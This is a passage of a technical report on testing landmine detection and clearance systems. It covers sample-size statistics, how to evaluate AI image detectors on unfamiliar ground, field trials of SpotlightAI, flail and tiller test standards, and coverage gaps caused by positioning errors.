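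This mistake is easy to make with camera-equipped robots, which may record dozens of images of every mine they approach. *MineInsight* (2025), a dataset for demining robots, has 15 inert mines on one track and 11 on each of two others. A model that recognised all 37 would have demonstrated a detection probability of at least 92%, regardless of how many images showed them. Recognising all 11 on one of the smaller tracks would demonstrate at least 76%.

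### Getting more from fewer targets

In a sequential test, the testers check the running total after each target and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an authority wants to reject a machine that detects 98% of mines and approve one that detects 99.5%, with a 5% risk of error in each case. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test starts with a ratio of 1. The testers multiply it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, for each detection, and by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, for each miss. They approve the machine if the ratio reaches 19 and reject it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

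A machine that misses nothing passes after 194 targets, and each miss adds about 92. A machine that misses three of the first 80 targets fails. The 99.5% machine would need about 325 targets on average, while a fixed-length test with the same two risks needs more than 500. The method assumes that the targets come in random order and that nobody changes the stopping rule. It saves more searching than digging, because the testers must still bury enough mines for a long test and let the ground settle. It also works better for a robot that reports each mine as it finds it than for a drone team that submits one map at the end.

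Another option is to fit a curve to results from several depths, so that mines at 5 and 15 centimetres also provide information about 10. Gaal used a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bd)), where d is the depth and the trial data determine a and b. This gives narrower limits than treating each depth separately, but only if detection declines along such a curve. Yvinec gives an example with ten targets at each of five depths, in which a radar only confirmed signals from a metal detector and so could never find more mines than the detector did. Yet the radar's fitted curve rose above the metal detector's below 15 centimetres.

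Bayesian methods let testers include earlier evidence. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs about the detection probability before the trial, and update it with the results. A beta distribution is convenient because its two parameters, a and b, behave like counts of earlier detections and misses. After s new detections and f new misses, they become a + s and b + f. With a flat prior (a = b = 1), 148 detections without a miss give a 95% probability that the machine meets the 98% requirement. That is one target fewer than the zero-miss rule requires. If the testers also count 100 detections without a miss from an earlier trial, they need only 48 new ones.

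That reduction depends on the old trial being as informative as the new one. If the first trial took place in dry sand and the machine will work in wet clay, or if the maker has since changed the software, the 100 detections may be very weak evidence. Testers can give them half weight, which raises the number of new targets to 98, but the weight is a matter of judgement, and the supplier has an interest in a high one. An authority should therefore set the prior itself and also ask for the result with a flat prior.

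### Records from real minefields

Operators find far more mines in the field than testers could bury. *Innovative clearance data model for demining operational data collection* (Evans, Bold and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Zimbabwe with the demining organisation APOPO. From September 2023 to March 2024, up to 36 deminers recorded 66 details for each of the 877 mines they found, including its depth and tilt, the soil, and the detector's serial number. Filling in each form took five to seven minutes and did not slow the clearance.

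Such records can make a test field more realistic. In CEN's basic test, all mines lie level with the switch on top, but 54.6% of the mines recorded in Zimbabwe had tilted after more than 40 years in the ground, and 6.3% were upside down. A robot tested only on level mines may do worse on these. The records are limited, though, because all 877 mines were R2M2s. The deminers also had trouble identifying soils, which makes it hard to compare detectors across soil types.

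The records also cannot establish a detection probability, because they include only mines that somebody found. A detector that missed half the mines in the field could produce the same list. The 99.7% that the zero-miss rule would give for 877 mines without a miss therefore does not apply here.

The minefields offer a partial solution because their mines lie in a pattern. Where one seems to be missing, APOPO's deminers dig out a box 1.1 metres square to a depth of 20 centimetres, then check deeper with a detector. If they recorded every mine found in ground a detector had already searched, they could count the detector's misses. Evans and colleagues suggest checking each signal with a second detector and recording both responses, to gather evidence for replacing the digging. This would show whether the second detector responds to mines that the first has found, but not how many mines both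 miss.

When deminers follow a robot, they can provide better evidence of its reliability if they search all the ground without seeing its map. Each mine they find is then a target in a blind test of the robot. If they find 50 mines and the robot had reported 49 of them, the result supports a detection probability of at least 90.9%. This assumes that the mines the deminers find are no easier for the robot to detect than the ones they miss. If the robot and the deminers both use metal detectors, both may miss plastic mines, and the robot's score will be too high.

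## Testing AI detectors on ground they have not seen

A perfect score on 149 targets supports a detection probability of 98% only for ground like the test field. This limit matters a great deal for software that finds mines in photographs, because the software learns what a mine looks like from examples that also show the grass, gravel and light of particular places. A new country, a wetter spring or a different camera can each cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the conditions of use.

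### How an image detector learns, and how testers score it

People draw a box around every mine they can see in thousands of photographs and label each box with the type of mine. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its boxes match the ones people drew. The trained model draws boxes on new photographs and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold.

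Testers then run the model on labelled photographs that they kept out of the training. A reported box usually counts as correct if it names the right type of mine and its overlap with the human's box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Two measures follow:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes the model reported

recall = correct boxes / all boxes people drew

A higher threshold normally improves precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the mine types. A perfect detector scores 1, but an mAP of 0.9 does not mean that the model finds 90% of the mines. In the field the model works at a single threshold, so an authority needs the recall and the false alarm rate at that threshold.

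Recall also differs from detection probability because it counts boxes in images, and one mine may appear in many images. Suppose a robot films ten mines. One lies on open gravel and appears in 91 frames, while the other nine lie in grass and appear in one frame each. A model that recognises only the mine on the gravel has a recall of 91% but has found one mine in ten. Conversely, if each mine appeared in ten frames and the model marked it in five, recall would be 50% even though the model had found every mine.

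People draw boxes only around mines they can see, so the model's recall does not fall when it misses a mine hidden under soil or thick grass. If 60% of the mines in a field are visible in the camera images and the model finds 70% of those, the detection probability for the field is 42%.

### From Italy to the United States

SULAND is a public dataset of video frames showing replicas of two small plastic mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) corrected its labels and used it to test 35 model configurations from nine families of detector. The corrected version has 33,771 images and 12,433 bounding boxes. The researchers trained every model on 22,756 images of grass and gravel in Italy, then tested it on 3,743 other Italian images and on 4,436 images from the United States, where the vegetation, slope, camera angle and appearance of the mines were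 different. The table shows five of the 35 configurations.

| Model | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.459 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.883 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 0.859 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.764 | 0.361 | 0.978 |
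| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 0.540 |

All 35 configurations had a lower mAP on the American images. The highest score was 0.908 on familiar ground in Italy and 0.799 on unfamiliar ground in the United States, and different models achieved them. A buyer who chose the model that scored highest in Italy would have got one that missed six out of ten boxes in the United States. A larger model would not reliably have helped, since the extra-large version of YOLOv12 did worse on the American images than the small one.

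RF-DETR-Large did best on the American images but still missed about a third of the boxes. The researchers had set its threshold on Italian images to balance precision and recall, so it might find more mines with a lower threshold. But because it was the best of 35 models, part of its lead may be luck, and a fair estimate would need images from a third site.

D-FINE-XLarge's errors are more misleading. Almost 98% of the boxes it drew on the American data were correct, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the boxes people had drawn. An analyst who checked its marks would confirm nearly all of them and might come to trust a model that misses most of the mines in view.

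Precision would also be much lower in a real survey, because 81% of the American images contain a mine and far fewer survey images would. Judging by its precision and recall, RF-DETR-Large produced roughly one false box for every 13 images. With the same recall and rate of false boxes on 10,000 drone images, 100 of which showed a mine, it would produce about 68 correct boxes and almost 800 false ones.

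The evidence is also weaker than the number of images suggests, because the 3,856 American boxes come from only ten folders of video, in which neighbouring frames show the same mine. Terrain, light, camera angle and the look of the mines all changed together, so the results cannot show which change reduced performance.

### Scores that depend on the labels and the split

The first version of SULAND, from 2024, contained many labelling faults. Some visible mines had no box, some boxes stayed in place after the mine had left the frame, and others were badly misplaced. Lekhak and colleagues redrew the labels by hand, frame by frame. In the Italian images, the original labels matched only 51.1% of the corrected boxes.

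To measure the effect of the new labels, the researchers trained five sizes of the detector YOLOv8 on the old labels and on the new ones. The average mAP on the Italian test images was 69.4% with the old labels for both training and testing, and 87.5% with the new labels for both. When the researchers scored the same detections from the new models against the old labels, the average fell to 43.0%, so changing the test labels alone halved the score.

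In the American images, the first version had also swapped the codes for the two mine types, so a correctly identified PFM-1 counted as an error. The models trained on the old labels scored an average of 10.1% there. Undoing the swap raised this to 35.0%, and using the corrected labels throughout raised it to 42.9%. Much of the apparent drop on American ground was a clerical error, but even after the correction the average still fell from 87.5% to 42.9%. A PMA-2 reported as a PFM-1 still alerts the deminer to a mine, so an acceptance test should count it as found and record the wrong type separately.

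Pictures in several folders show flags, stickers or other markers beside the mines. The corrected boxes leave these out where possible, but a model can still learn to detect the markers instead of the mines, just as a thermal camera can respond to a freshly dug hole.

The way testers divide the images can also inflate a score. Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines*, trained a detector to find the PFM-1 and its casing in images from seven drone flights. It reached an mAP of 99.3% when they trained it on a random 70% of the images and tested it on the rest, but only 71.5% when they trained it on six flights from 2019 and tested it on a whole flight from 2017. A random split puts images from the same flight, and possibly of the same mine, in both the training and test sets. The detectors of 2020 are out of date,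 but any supplier can still inflate a score by splitting the images at random.

### What the public datasets leave out

Three other public datasets might serve for training or testing. *AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025) combines colour and thermal drone images. *MineInsight*, the dataset for ground robots, includes everyday objects that a detector might mistake for mines. *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) provides aerial images of the seeded field in Oklahoma, taken with a hyperspectral camera, which splits light into many narrow bands of colour to help tell materials apart.

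| Dataset | Sensors | Targets | Conditions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLID | Colour and thermal cameras on a drone, at 5–20 m | 21 inert mines on the surface | One site in Kansas, in January and May | Other terrain and soils; buried mines |
| *MineInsight* | Colour, infrared and thermal cameras and laser scanners on a ground robot | 15 inert mines, 20 everyday objects | Three short tracks, one overcast spell in late autumn | Other seasons and weather; views from the air |
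| Hyperspectral set | 270 bands of visible and near-infrared light, from a drone at about 21 m | 143 inert items, from surface to fully buried | One field, in June 2024 | Other sites, seasons and flight heights |

None of the three datasets lets testers train a model in one region and test it in another. Judging by the counts, AMLID's 12,078 images come from only 1,098 separate views, each blended at 11 levels between colour and thermal, so they vary much less than 12,078 separate views would. The 14,905 labels in the test images cover only 21 mines, so even a perfect score would only demonstrate a detection probability of at least 87%.

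Anti-tank mines account for 79% of those labels, so they dominate any average. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká, 2025) reports a best mAP of 86.8%, but detection accuracy was 61.9% for anti-tank mines and only 19.2% for the smaller antipersonnel mines. Models trained on several seasons and times of day did 1.8% to 9.6% better than models trained on one season, which is a good reason to ask a supplier when its training images were taken.

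A supplier short of real photographs may offer artificial ones instead. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) replaced half of AMLID's training images with computer-generated scenes or altered versions of real photographs, and mean average precision (mAP) fell by only 1.7% to 2.6%. A third kind of artificial image reduced it by 17.3% to 19.9%. Some artificial images could therefore save much of the work of photographing mines. But the test images came from the same Kansas site as the real training images, so the experiment does not show that artificial images prepare a model for a new country.

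A detector trained on one dataset can fail completely on another. *MineInsight* reports that YOLOv8, trained on the first version of SULAND, produced no reliable detections on the MineInsight tracks. This was a severe test, because only one of the 15 mines in MineInsight, the PFM-1, also appears in SULAND, and the faulty labels may have worsened the result. A detector could face the same problem in a country where nobody has listed every type of mine.

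The test field in the hyperspectral set changed in the year between laying the items and flying over them. Plants grew over some surface mines, rain flooded several objects and some buried ones resurfaced. These changes made the field more realistic, but its original records no longer describe what a camera can see, so testers need to check the state of every target on the day of the flight.

### Flagging unreliable outputs

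A detector would be safer on new ground if it could signal when its output was unreliable. The confidence score does not do this dependably, because a model can give a high score to a wrong answer. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, tried another method. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only during training. The researchers kept it on afterwards and ran each image through the network 100 times, with a different selection each time. If the output of run i is yᵢ, then

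prediction = ȳ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

uncertainty = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where N is the number of runs. When the runs disagree, the uncertainty is high, and a person can look at the image again.

The model classified all 248 clean test images correctly. The researchers then altered an image of a grenade in ways that a person would hardly notice. The model misclassified every altered version they showed, and its uncertainty rose from 0.222 to between 0.278 and 5.614. The larger increases are encouraging, but one noisy image that the model classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839. A threshold low enough to catch the error at 0.278 would also flag that correct answer, and one above 0.839 would miss several errors. The researchers did not set a threshold, and all their images were simulated.

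Their model's task was also easier than detection, because every image showed an object and the model only had to identify it. In a survey, the dangerous error is a mine that the detector draws no box around, and an uncertainty estimate for each box cannot reveal that miss. An operator could instead flag whole images that look unlike the training data and treat that ground as unsearched. Testers would have to check that these flags appear where the detector misses mines.

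The software's probabilities can still help with objects it has found. *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* (2026) describes a classifier that used electromagnetic readings and labelled a real munition as scrap, while also giving it a high probability of being a 105 mm shell. The researchers added a safety rule that changes an object's label from scrap to ordnance if the probability of any type of ordnance reaches 25%.

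A 25% threshold implies that missing a piece of ordnance is three times as bad as a needless dig. Most people would consider a miss far worse than that. If the chance that an object is ordnance is p, digging it up is worthwhile when p times the loss from a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from a needless dig. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold should therefore be 1%.

Such a rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Testers can check this by digging up, say, 200 objects that the model rated 25% likely to be ordnance and seeing whether about 50 of them are. They would have to repeat the check on new ground, because a distribution shift can distort the probabilities as well as the detections.

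### A field comparison in Ukraine

SpotlightAI, from the American company Safe Pro, marks ordnance in drone images for a person to confirm. Norwegian People's Aid has used it in Ukraine on more than a million images. Before any detailed results were published, Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) reported a productivity gain of over 800%, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advertises a potential 90% cut in image analysis time.

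The charity's own study, Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* (2026), supports much smaller gains. It compared two survey teams over about six weeks in August and September 2025. One team used SpotlightAI and the other analysed its drone images by eye.

| | Without SpotlightAI | With SpotlightAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Villages or sites | 11 | 4 |
| Total area of the sites (m²) | 1,090,000 | 800,400 |
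| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Size of those areas (m²) | 18,655 | 39,072 |
| Hazardous area mapped per person-hour (m²) | 57.66 | 119.85 |
| Hazardous share of site area | 1.71% | 4.88% |

The team with SpotlightAI mapped about twice as much hazardous area per hour of work as the other team. It spent about as long analysing images but flew for twice as long, so it probably had more images to analyse. Its analysis took about half as long per hour of flying, which would be a useful saving, though well short of 90%. The extra flying, rather than the software, could also explain why this team mapped more.

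Htut also calls the team with SpotlightAI 2.85 times more accurate, because 4.88% is 2.85 times 1.71%. This ratio does not measure accuracy, since the teams worked in different villages and two equally good teams would produce the same result if one set of villages had 2.85 times the share of mined land. Random assignment does little to even out such differences when one team has four sites and the other 11, and each finds only two hazardous areas.

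A team can also score higher on this measure by drawing its boundaries too wide. If it drew a hazardous area twice as long and twice as wide as it was, its "accuracy" would quadruple, and deminers would then spend months clearing empty ground. Htut explains elsewhere in the study that a good survey produces tighter boundaries, which would lower the score. Comparing the teams by site area covered per hour would reverse the result, because the team without SpotlightAI covered 37% more.

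The study also reports that, over one year, surveys using SpotlightAI covered 13.4% of the charity's sites but 76.4% of the hazardous area it identified. This comparison has a similar problem, because teams may have flown more drones where they already expected mines. The total also includes some flights over known hazardous areas before clearance, and in September 2024 the area recorded in SpotlightAI exceeded all the area the charity's survey teams mapped that month.

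Htut acknowledges that the study cannot establish cause and calls for larger samples. A better design would send both teams to the same villages, keep each team from seeing the other's maps, and compare the maps with what deminers later find. That could take years, but a test on a seeded field could give an answer much sooner. Until then, the study gives a programme some reason to try SpotlightAI for directing survey teams. It has no evidence about how many mines the software misses, so it cannot justify cancelling land where the software marked nothing.

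### Holding out whole sites, seasons and mine types

A test for new ground has to keep back entire groups of images, because single images from a familiar site are too easy. An authority could require the following steps:

1. The supplier lists every site, date, camera and mine type in its training data, then freezes the model and its threshold. A later update needs fresh approval.
2. The supplier trains trial versions of the model that each leave out one site, and tests each version on the site it has not seen. It repeats this with seasons and with mine types. Changing one factor at a time shows which kind of shift does the most harm.
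3. The authority tests the frozen model on seeded ground that the supplier has never photographed. The ground includes everyday rubbish, and no flags or other markers are visible.
4. Two people label the images independently, using the recorded position of every target, and settle their differences before anyone sees the model's output.
5. Testers count each mine once, however many images show it, and include the mines that no camera could see. They report false alarms per hectare and give separate results for each site, season and type.

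Any mine type missing from the model's training data should be treated as undetectable until a test shows otherwise. The result from the worst-performing test group is a better guide than the average, because the next site may resemble that group.

The rule for sample sizes applies to sites as well as to mines. If a detector meets its requirement at all of five randomly chosen new sites, the result supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that it would do so at 55% or more of similar sites. Passing at all of ten sites would raise that figure to 74%. Reaching 90% would take 29 sites, however many mines each one held, which is more than most programmes could afford to test.

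A cheaper safeguard is to test the detector at each new location. Before surveying the wheat field, the operator could lay inert mines on safe ground nearby with the same soil and crop, then fly over them at the planned height. Finding all of 29 mines would support a detection probability of at least 90% for mines laid that way, which may be enough for directing a survey team. To cancel land because the drone found nothing, the operator would need to find all of 149 mines of each expected type, including some as well hidden as the real ones. A test on stubble in October would not cover a flight over standing wheat the following June.

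## Testing machines that clear or search the ground

A test of a flail, tiller or excavator has to establish what the machine leaves in the soil, what condition those items are in, and whether the machine covered the whole area. Coverage matters just as much for a robot that only carries a detector.

### How machines leave mines behind

The strikes of a flail's hammers should overlap, but GICHD's *A Handbook of Mechanical Demining* (2009) warns that some flails leave ridges of untouched soil, especially when they drive too fast. If the flail's shaft turns 300 times a minute and the machine advances 15 metres a minute, each hammer lands every 5 centimetres. At twice the forward speed, it lands every 10 centimetres, wider than some small antipersonnel mines. On some flails one engine drives both the wheels and the shaft, so the hammers slow down in hard ground while the machine keeps moving.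 A robot's log should therefore record shaft speed as well as position.

A hammer can also hit a mine without setting it off. The mine may break up and leave a working detonator in the soil, or fly out of the machine's path. In GICHD's trials, most mines that did not detonate stayed within two metres of their original positions, but one travelled 65 metres. Most flew straight ahead, where the flail would usually hit them again. The dangerous ones are those that land on ground a team has already cleared. Sri Lanka's standard *Mechanical Demining* (National Steering Committee for Mine Action, 2010) advises against using small flails on known rows of mines, because the flails can break the mines, drive them deeper or throw them onto safe ground.

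Tillers seem to work best at depths of 10 to 20 centimetres. In some wet soils, earth piles up ahead of the toothed drum, and a mine can roll along in the pile without reaching the teeth. Small mines may also slip under the drum in a layer of loose debris, although GICHD calls this effect unproven. Open-frame drums let the soil escape, which should reduce both problems.

An excavator removes the soil so that people or a sifter can search it, often elsewhere. GICHD rates this among the most reliable methods. The typical errors are spilling soil from an overfull bucket and pushing contaminated soil into the cleared lane. Sri Lanka therefore limits each load to three-quarters of a bucket and requires each new lane to overlap the last by at least 50 centimetres.

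Machines can also make the follow-on search harder. Loosened soil takes up more space, so a flail that works to 20 centimetres raises the surface by 5 centimetres if the soil expands by a quarter. A mine that it missed at 12 centimetres may then lie 17 centimetres down. According to GICHD, the extra soil can put missed mines beyond the reach of some metal detectors. Broken mines also scatter explosive, which makes it difficult for dogs to work there for some time. The follow-on search is therefore not independent of the first, so an authority should test the follow-on team on ground that the machine has churned up.

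### The performance test

The main test procedure for these machines is CEN's workshop agreement CWA 15044, *Test and evaluation of demining machines* (2009). It has separate performance, survivability and acceptance tests. CEN wrote it mainly for flails and tillers, but testers can adapt it to sifters by counting the mines the machine removes.

For the performance test, testers fill one lane with gravel, one with sand and one with topsoil, and compact each to a set density. They bury 150 targets in each lane, with 50 flush with the surface, 50 at 10 centimetres and 50 at the greatest depth the manufacturer claims. The standard target is a plastic cylinder 5 to 7.5 centimetres across, which triggers under a load of 10 to 15 kilograms. Thin fibreboards buried across the lane show how deep the tool has cut.

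The machine drives through at a constant speed. The testers then collect the targets and sort them into four groups:

- triggered, as a real mine would have been;
- mechanically neutralised, meaning broken and unable to fire;
- live damaged, meaning broken but still able to fire;
- live, meaning untouched.

A neutralised mine may still leave explosive or a detonator in the soil. CEN leaves others to decide which remnants are hazardous. Sri Lanka does not accept land as cleared if it contains detonators or pieces of explosive more than 15 millimetres across, so a machine could neutralise every target and still leave land that fails this requirement. The buyer therefore needs all four counts rather than a single "clearance rate".

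In an example from CEN, a machine clears 45 of 50 targets, so its true clearance rate is estimated at between 78% and 97%. A second machine that clears 43 is not significantly worse. By the same method, even clearing all 50 would support only a claim of at least 93%, and only for the soil and depth tested.

Testers sometimes cannot find all the targets after a trial. CEN allows the trial director to leave a few missing ones out of the total if the report makes this clear. In a trial with 50 targets, 45 successes and two missing targets, this raises the score from 90% to 94%. For land that people will walk on, it is safer to count missing targets as live.

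The prepared lanes make results comparable but leave out many conditions that cause trouble in a minefield, such as ditches, rocks, wires and rough ground, which CEN lists as subjects for future work. All the targets lie within the middle half of the tool's width, so the test provides no evidence about how well the tool works at its edges, where one pass has to meet the next.

The agreement also calls for at least eight hours of continuous work at full depth. If breakdowns occur at a constant rate, eight hours without one shows with 95% confidence only that the average time between breakdowns is at least 2.7 hours. *“Standards” for T&E of Demining Machines for Mine Action*, a 2004 set of slides from the Swedish EOD and Demining Centre (SWEDEC), also calls for manufacturers to provide records of six consecutive eight-hour days. If the machine had no breakdowns in those 48 hours, the minimum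 average would rise to 16 hours.

### Survivability and acceptance

The survivability test uses 240 grams of TNT to represent an antipersonnel mine and 8 kilograms for an anti-tank mine. Testers set off the smallest charge first, under the centre of the tool. Depending on the damage, they may set off another at the end of the tool. If the machine carries an operator, they also place a charge where it would do that person the most harm, such as under the wheel nearest the cab, and measure the pressure and acceleration inside the cab. CEN considers it worthless to report that a machine "survived" a 10-kilogram blast without stating where the charge was and describing the damage.

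A robot could survive the blast but work badly afterwards because its antenna or detector had moved. The agreement has no specific check for this. Testers could add one by having the robot follow a surveyed line and search for a few known targets before and after the blast.

The acceptance test takes place in the country where the machine will work. SWEDEC's slides describe driving the machine against 20 antipersonnel and five anti-tank mines in a live minefield, using a Croatian method. The 2009 agreement keeps these numbers but moves this part of the test to safe ground and lets the authority choose live mines or substitutes. Light machines are tested only against the antipersonnel mines. Destroying all 25 mines would support a success rate of only about 89%, so this part is more useful for identifying unsuitable machines than for confirming good ones. CEN also lets the parties agree to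 repeat it after a disappointing result. An authority that allows this should record and count the first result.

The machine then works in a real suspected area of three hectares if it is light, five if it is medium-sized and eight if it is heavy. The testers log its breakdowns, working hours and fuel, and take 20 depth measurements for every five hours of effective work. Afterwards, deminers or dogs search the same ground. If the area held enough mines, the testers can estimate a rough success rate by comparing how many the machine destroyed with how many it left behind.

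CEN's 2009 text replaced the first edition (2004) and appears to be the latest. The British catalogue lists the 2009 text as current. An entry for the Danish version, DS's *Test and evaluation of demining machines* (2010), lists that version as inactive but "most current". Like CEN's procedure for metal detectors, the 2009 text has never been an official European standard, so it binds a supplier only if a contract or national rule requires it.

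### When someone must search behind the machine

IMAS 09.50, the international standard on mechanical demining, dates from 2007. According to GICHD, the standard groups machines by main use: destroying mines, preparing the ground for other teams, or carrying detection equipment in a vehicle that protects its occupants from blasts. Sri Lanka's standard states that no available machine can meet the IMAS definition of clearance on its own.

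Another workshop agreement, CWA 15832 from 2008, covers follow-on in more detail. It distinguishes between preparing ground for other teams and processing it to find mines, clear them or prove that there are none. It also treats ground where the machine has met a hazard separately from ground where it has not. The agreement's status is doubtful: it was withdrawn in Ireland in December 2010 and has been listed as invalid in Estonia since March 2016, but the British catalogue still shows it as current. An authority that wants to use the agreement's rules should therefore write them into the national standard instead of just citing it.

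Sri Lanka's standard has rules for the same three purposes, and for soil that teams take away to search:

| Purpose of the machine | Follow-on in Sri Lanka |
|---|---|
| Find mines (technical survey) | Required where it meets a hazard; otherwise may be unnecessary if the machine has proved itself on similar hazards in similar conditions |
| Clear mines | Always required |
| Prove that there are no mines | Required if it meets a hazard |
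| Remove soil for searching elsewhere | Not required on the original ground, if checks at the other site are adequate |

The condition about similar hazards is only as reliable as the test that supports it. If a flail has destroyed 50 mines in prepared sand, that does not show it will work on stony ground. If it detonates nothing there, the ground may still contain mines that stones protected from the flail.

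Other countries are stricter. LMAC's *Mechanical Demining* (2020) states that machines built to detonate pressure mines rarely do so reliably, and very rarely detonate other munitions. Lebanon therefore requires a follow-up search wherever teams expect explosive hazards. South Sudan's current rules, in the National Mine Action Authority's *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025), require deminers to search all the ground below the surface "at all times" after mechanical work. Operators must also mark skip areas, the places the machine could not work, and have them searched before the land counts as cleared.

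The same chapter describes using machines so that other teams need to deploy only where mines are proven to exist, which is hard to reconcile with searching all the ground. An operator who hopes to do less follow-on work where mines have not been proven should first get a written decision from the authority.

South Sudan's own test for flails and tillers uses no mines. The operator buries six chipboard sheets at five-metre intervals across a 35-metre strip, and the machine has to cut every sheet to a depth of at least 13 centimetres across the width of its tool. The machine repeats the strip until it reaches that depth, and must then make the same number of passes in the field. A machine could pass this test and still throw mines aside, which is acceptable where deminers search everything afterwards, but not where the machine is supposed to replace part of their search.

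### Gaps between passes

A driver can usually see the edge of the previous pass and steer along it. Dust from a flail can hide that edge, and GICHD suggests steering by GPS or a gyrocompass when this happens. A self-driving machine always relies on its estimated position, so if the estimate is wrong, it can leave a strip untouched and record it as finished.

Suppose a machine drives parallel passes with a planned overlap of 20 centimetres, which is South Sudan's minimum for the lightest machines. Its sideways error on each pass is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A gap opens wherever two neighbouring passes drift apart by more than 20 centimetres. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07 centimetres, and

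chance of a gap = P(Z > 20 / 7.07) = P(Z > 2.83) ≈ 0.0023

where Z is a standard normal variable. There is therefore a gap at about 0.2% of the points along the line where two passes meet.

These gaps average about 2 centimetres wide. A robot that searches a lane 1.3 metres wide, as NEO-1 does, would need 91 passes to cover a one-hectare square. The 90 lines between passes would total nine kilometres. About 21 metres of that would have a gap, and the gaps would cover less than half a square metre. About 1.8 metres would have a gap wider than the five centimetres that the wheat field's requirement allows. Increasing the overlap to 30 centimetres would reduce that length to a few millimetres but add about nine passes.

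The calculation fails when one fault affects many passes. For example, if the antenna sits 10 centimetres to the left of where the software assumes it is, the tool always runs 10 centimetres to the right of its planned line. The tool therefore shifts east on northbound passes and west on southbound ones, and the overlap alternates between 40 centimetres and zero. Where the overlap is zero, random errors open a gap at half of all points. Over the whole field, gaps appear at 25% of points, more than 100 times as many as the formula predicts.

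Many positioning systems use a reference station at a known point to correct satellite errors. If somebody moves the station 50 centimetres overnight without entering its new position, all the next day's passes shift together. They still overlap one another, but if they shift away from the previous day's work, they leave a gap 30 centimetres wide along the whole 100-metre field. A row of mines could lie entirely within those 30 square metres of unsearched ground. If the station's entered position was wrong from the start, the gap lies along the edge of the field instead.

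South Sudan requires an overlap of 50 centimetres for medium and heavy machines and 30 centimetres for small ones. The 50-centimetre overlap would almost completely compensate for the antenna fault, but it would leave no margin with the misplaced reference station.

### Checking the coverage log

A coverage map should show the tool's actual path, which may differ from the planned route. The checker plots the recorded positions at the tool's full working width, then removes every stretch where the tool was raised, the detector was off, the speed exceeded the tested limit or the position was uncertain. Any blank ground inside the boundary is a skip area. Stops need particular attention. After any interruption, including a lost radio link, South Sudan's rules require a flail or tiller to restart at least one metre behind where it stopped.

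This check cannot reveal the antenna or reference station fault, because the log contains the same wrong positions that steered the machine. Someone has to measure the ground independently. For a flail or tiller, a tape measure is enough:

overlap = 2 × tool width − combined width of two neighbouring lanes

If a tiller is 3.48 metres wide and two neighbouring lanes together measure 6.46 metres, the lanes overlap by 50 centimetres. The checker should measure at least two neighbouring overlaps, because the antenna fault makes one too wide and the next too narrow. The checker should also measure the join between one day's work and the next.

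A robot that carries a detector doesn't mark the ground it has searched, so testers can fit a chalk marker at each end of its sensor during a trial. Randomly placed targets are a poor substitute. Even with 150 targets in a hectare, there is a 64% chance that none lies in a 30-centimetre gap running the length of the field. A line of steel washers placed 15 centimetres apart across all the lanes would be much more likely to expose the gap, because the gap has to cross the line.

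On a real site, the robot can start each day by driving over a surveyed mark on safe ground, once in each direction. A position error that is the same both ways suggests a problem with the reference station, while one that switches sides with the direction of travel suggests a problem with the antenna. Before approving the machine, testers should also deliberately move the reference station and check whether the robot stops or keeps going and records the search as complete.

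## Testing robots that handle ordnance

A robot that handles ordnance may be unable to correct a mistake, because one clumsy movement can set off the item in its gripper. If a search robot skips a strip of ground, by contrast, a later search may still find what it missed.

An EOD robot may have to approach an item, look at it from several sides, move it or place a charge beside it, and withdraw. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) reported that teams used such robots mainly to inspect suspicious items and deliver explosives to destroy them, usually with a technician at the controls.

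A robot that gets stuck on the way to a munition wastes time and may block the route. A much worse failure is to drop or bump the munition, which can cause an explosion or leave a damaged item for a technician to deal with. A single success rate combines these two kinds of failure, so a test should record separately whether the robot finished the task, stopped without disturbing the item, or disturbed it.

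### The NIST and ASTM tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the development of tests for "response robots", which emergency services and armed forces use. The standards organisation ASTM International publishes the tests. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, there are more than 50 test methods, and buyers have used the ground robot tests to specify over $60 million worth of robots. The methods cover driving, dexterity, strength, camera sharpness, radio communication and operator skill. *ASTM E3380/E3380M-23* (2023) added a test of endurance on rough terrain.

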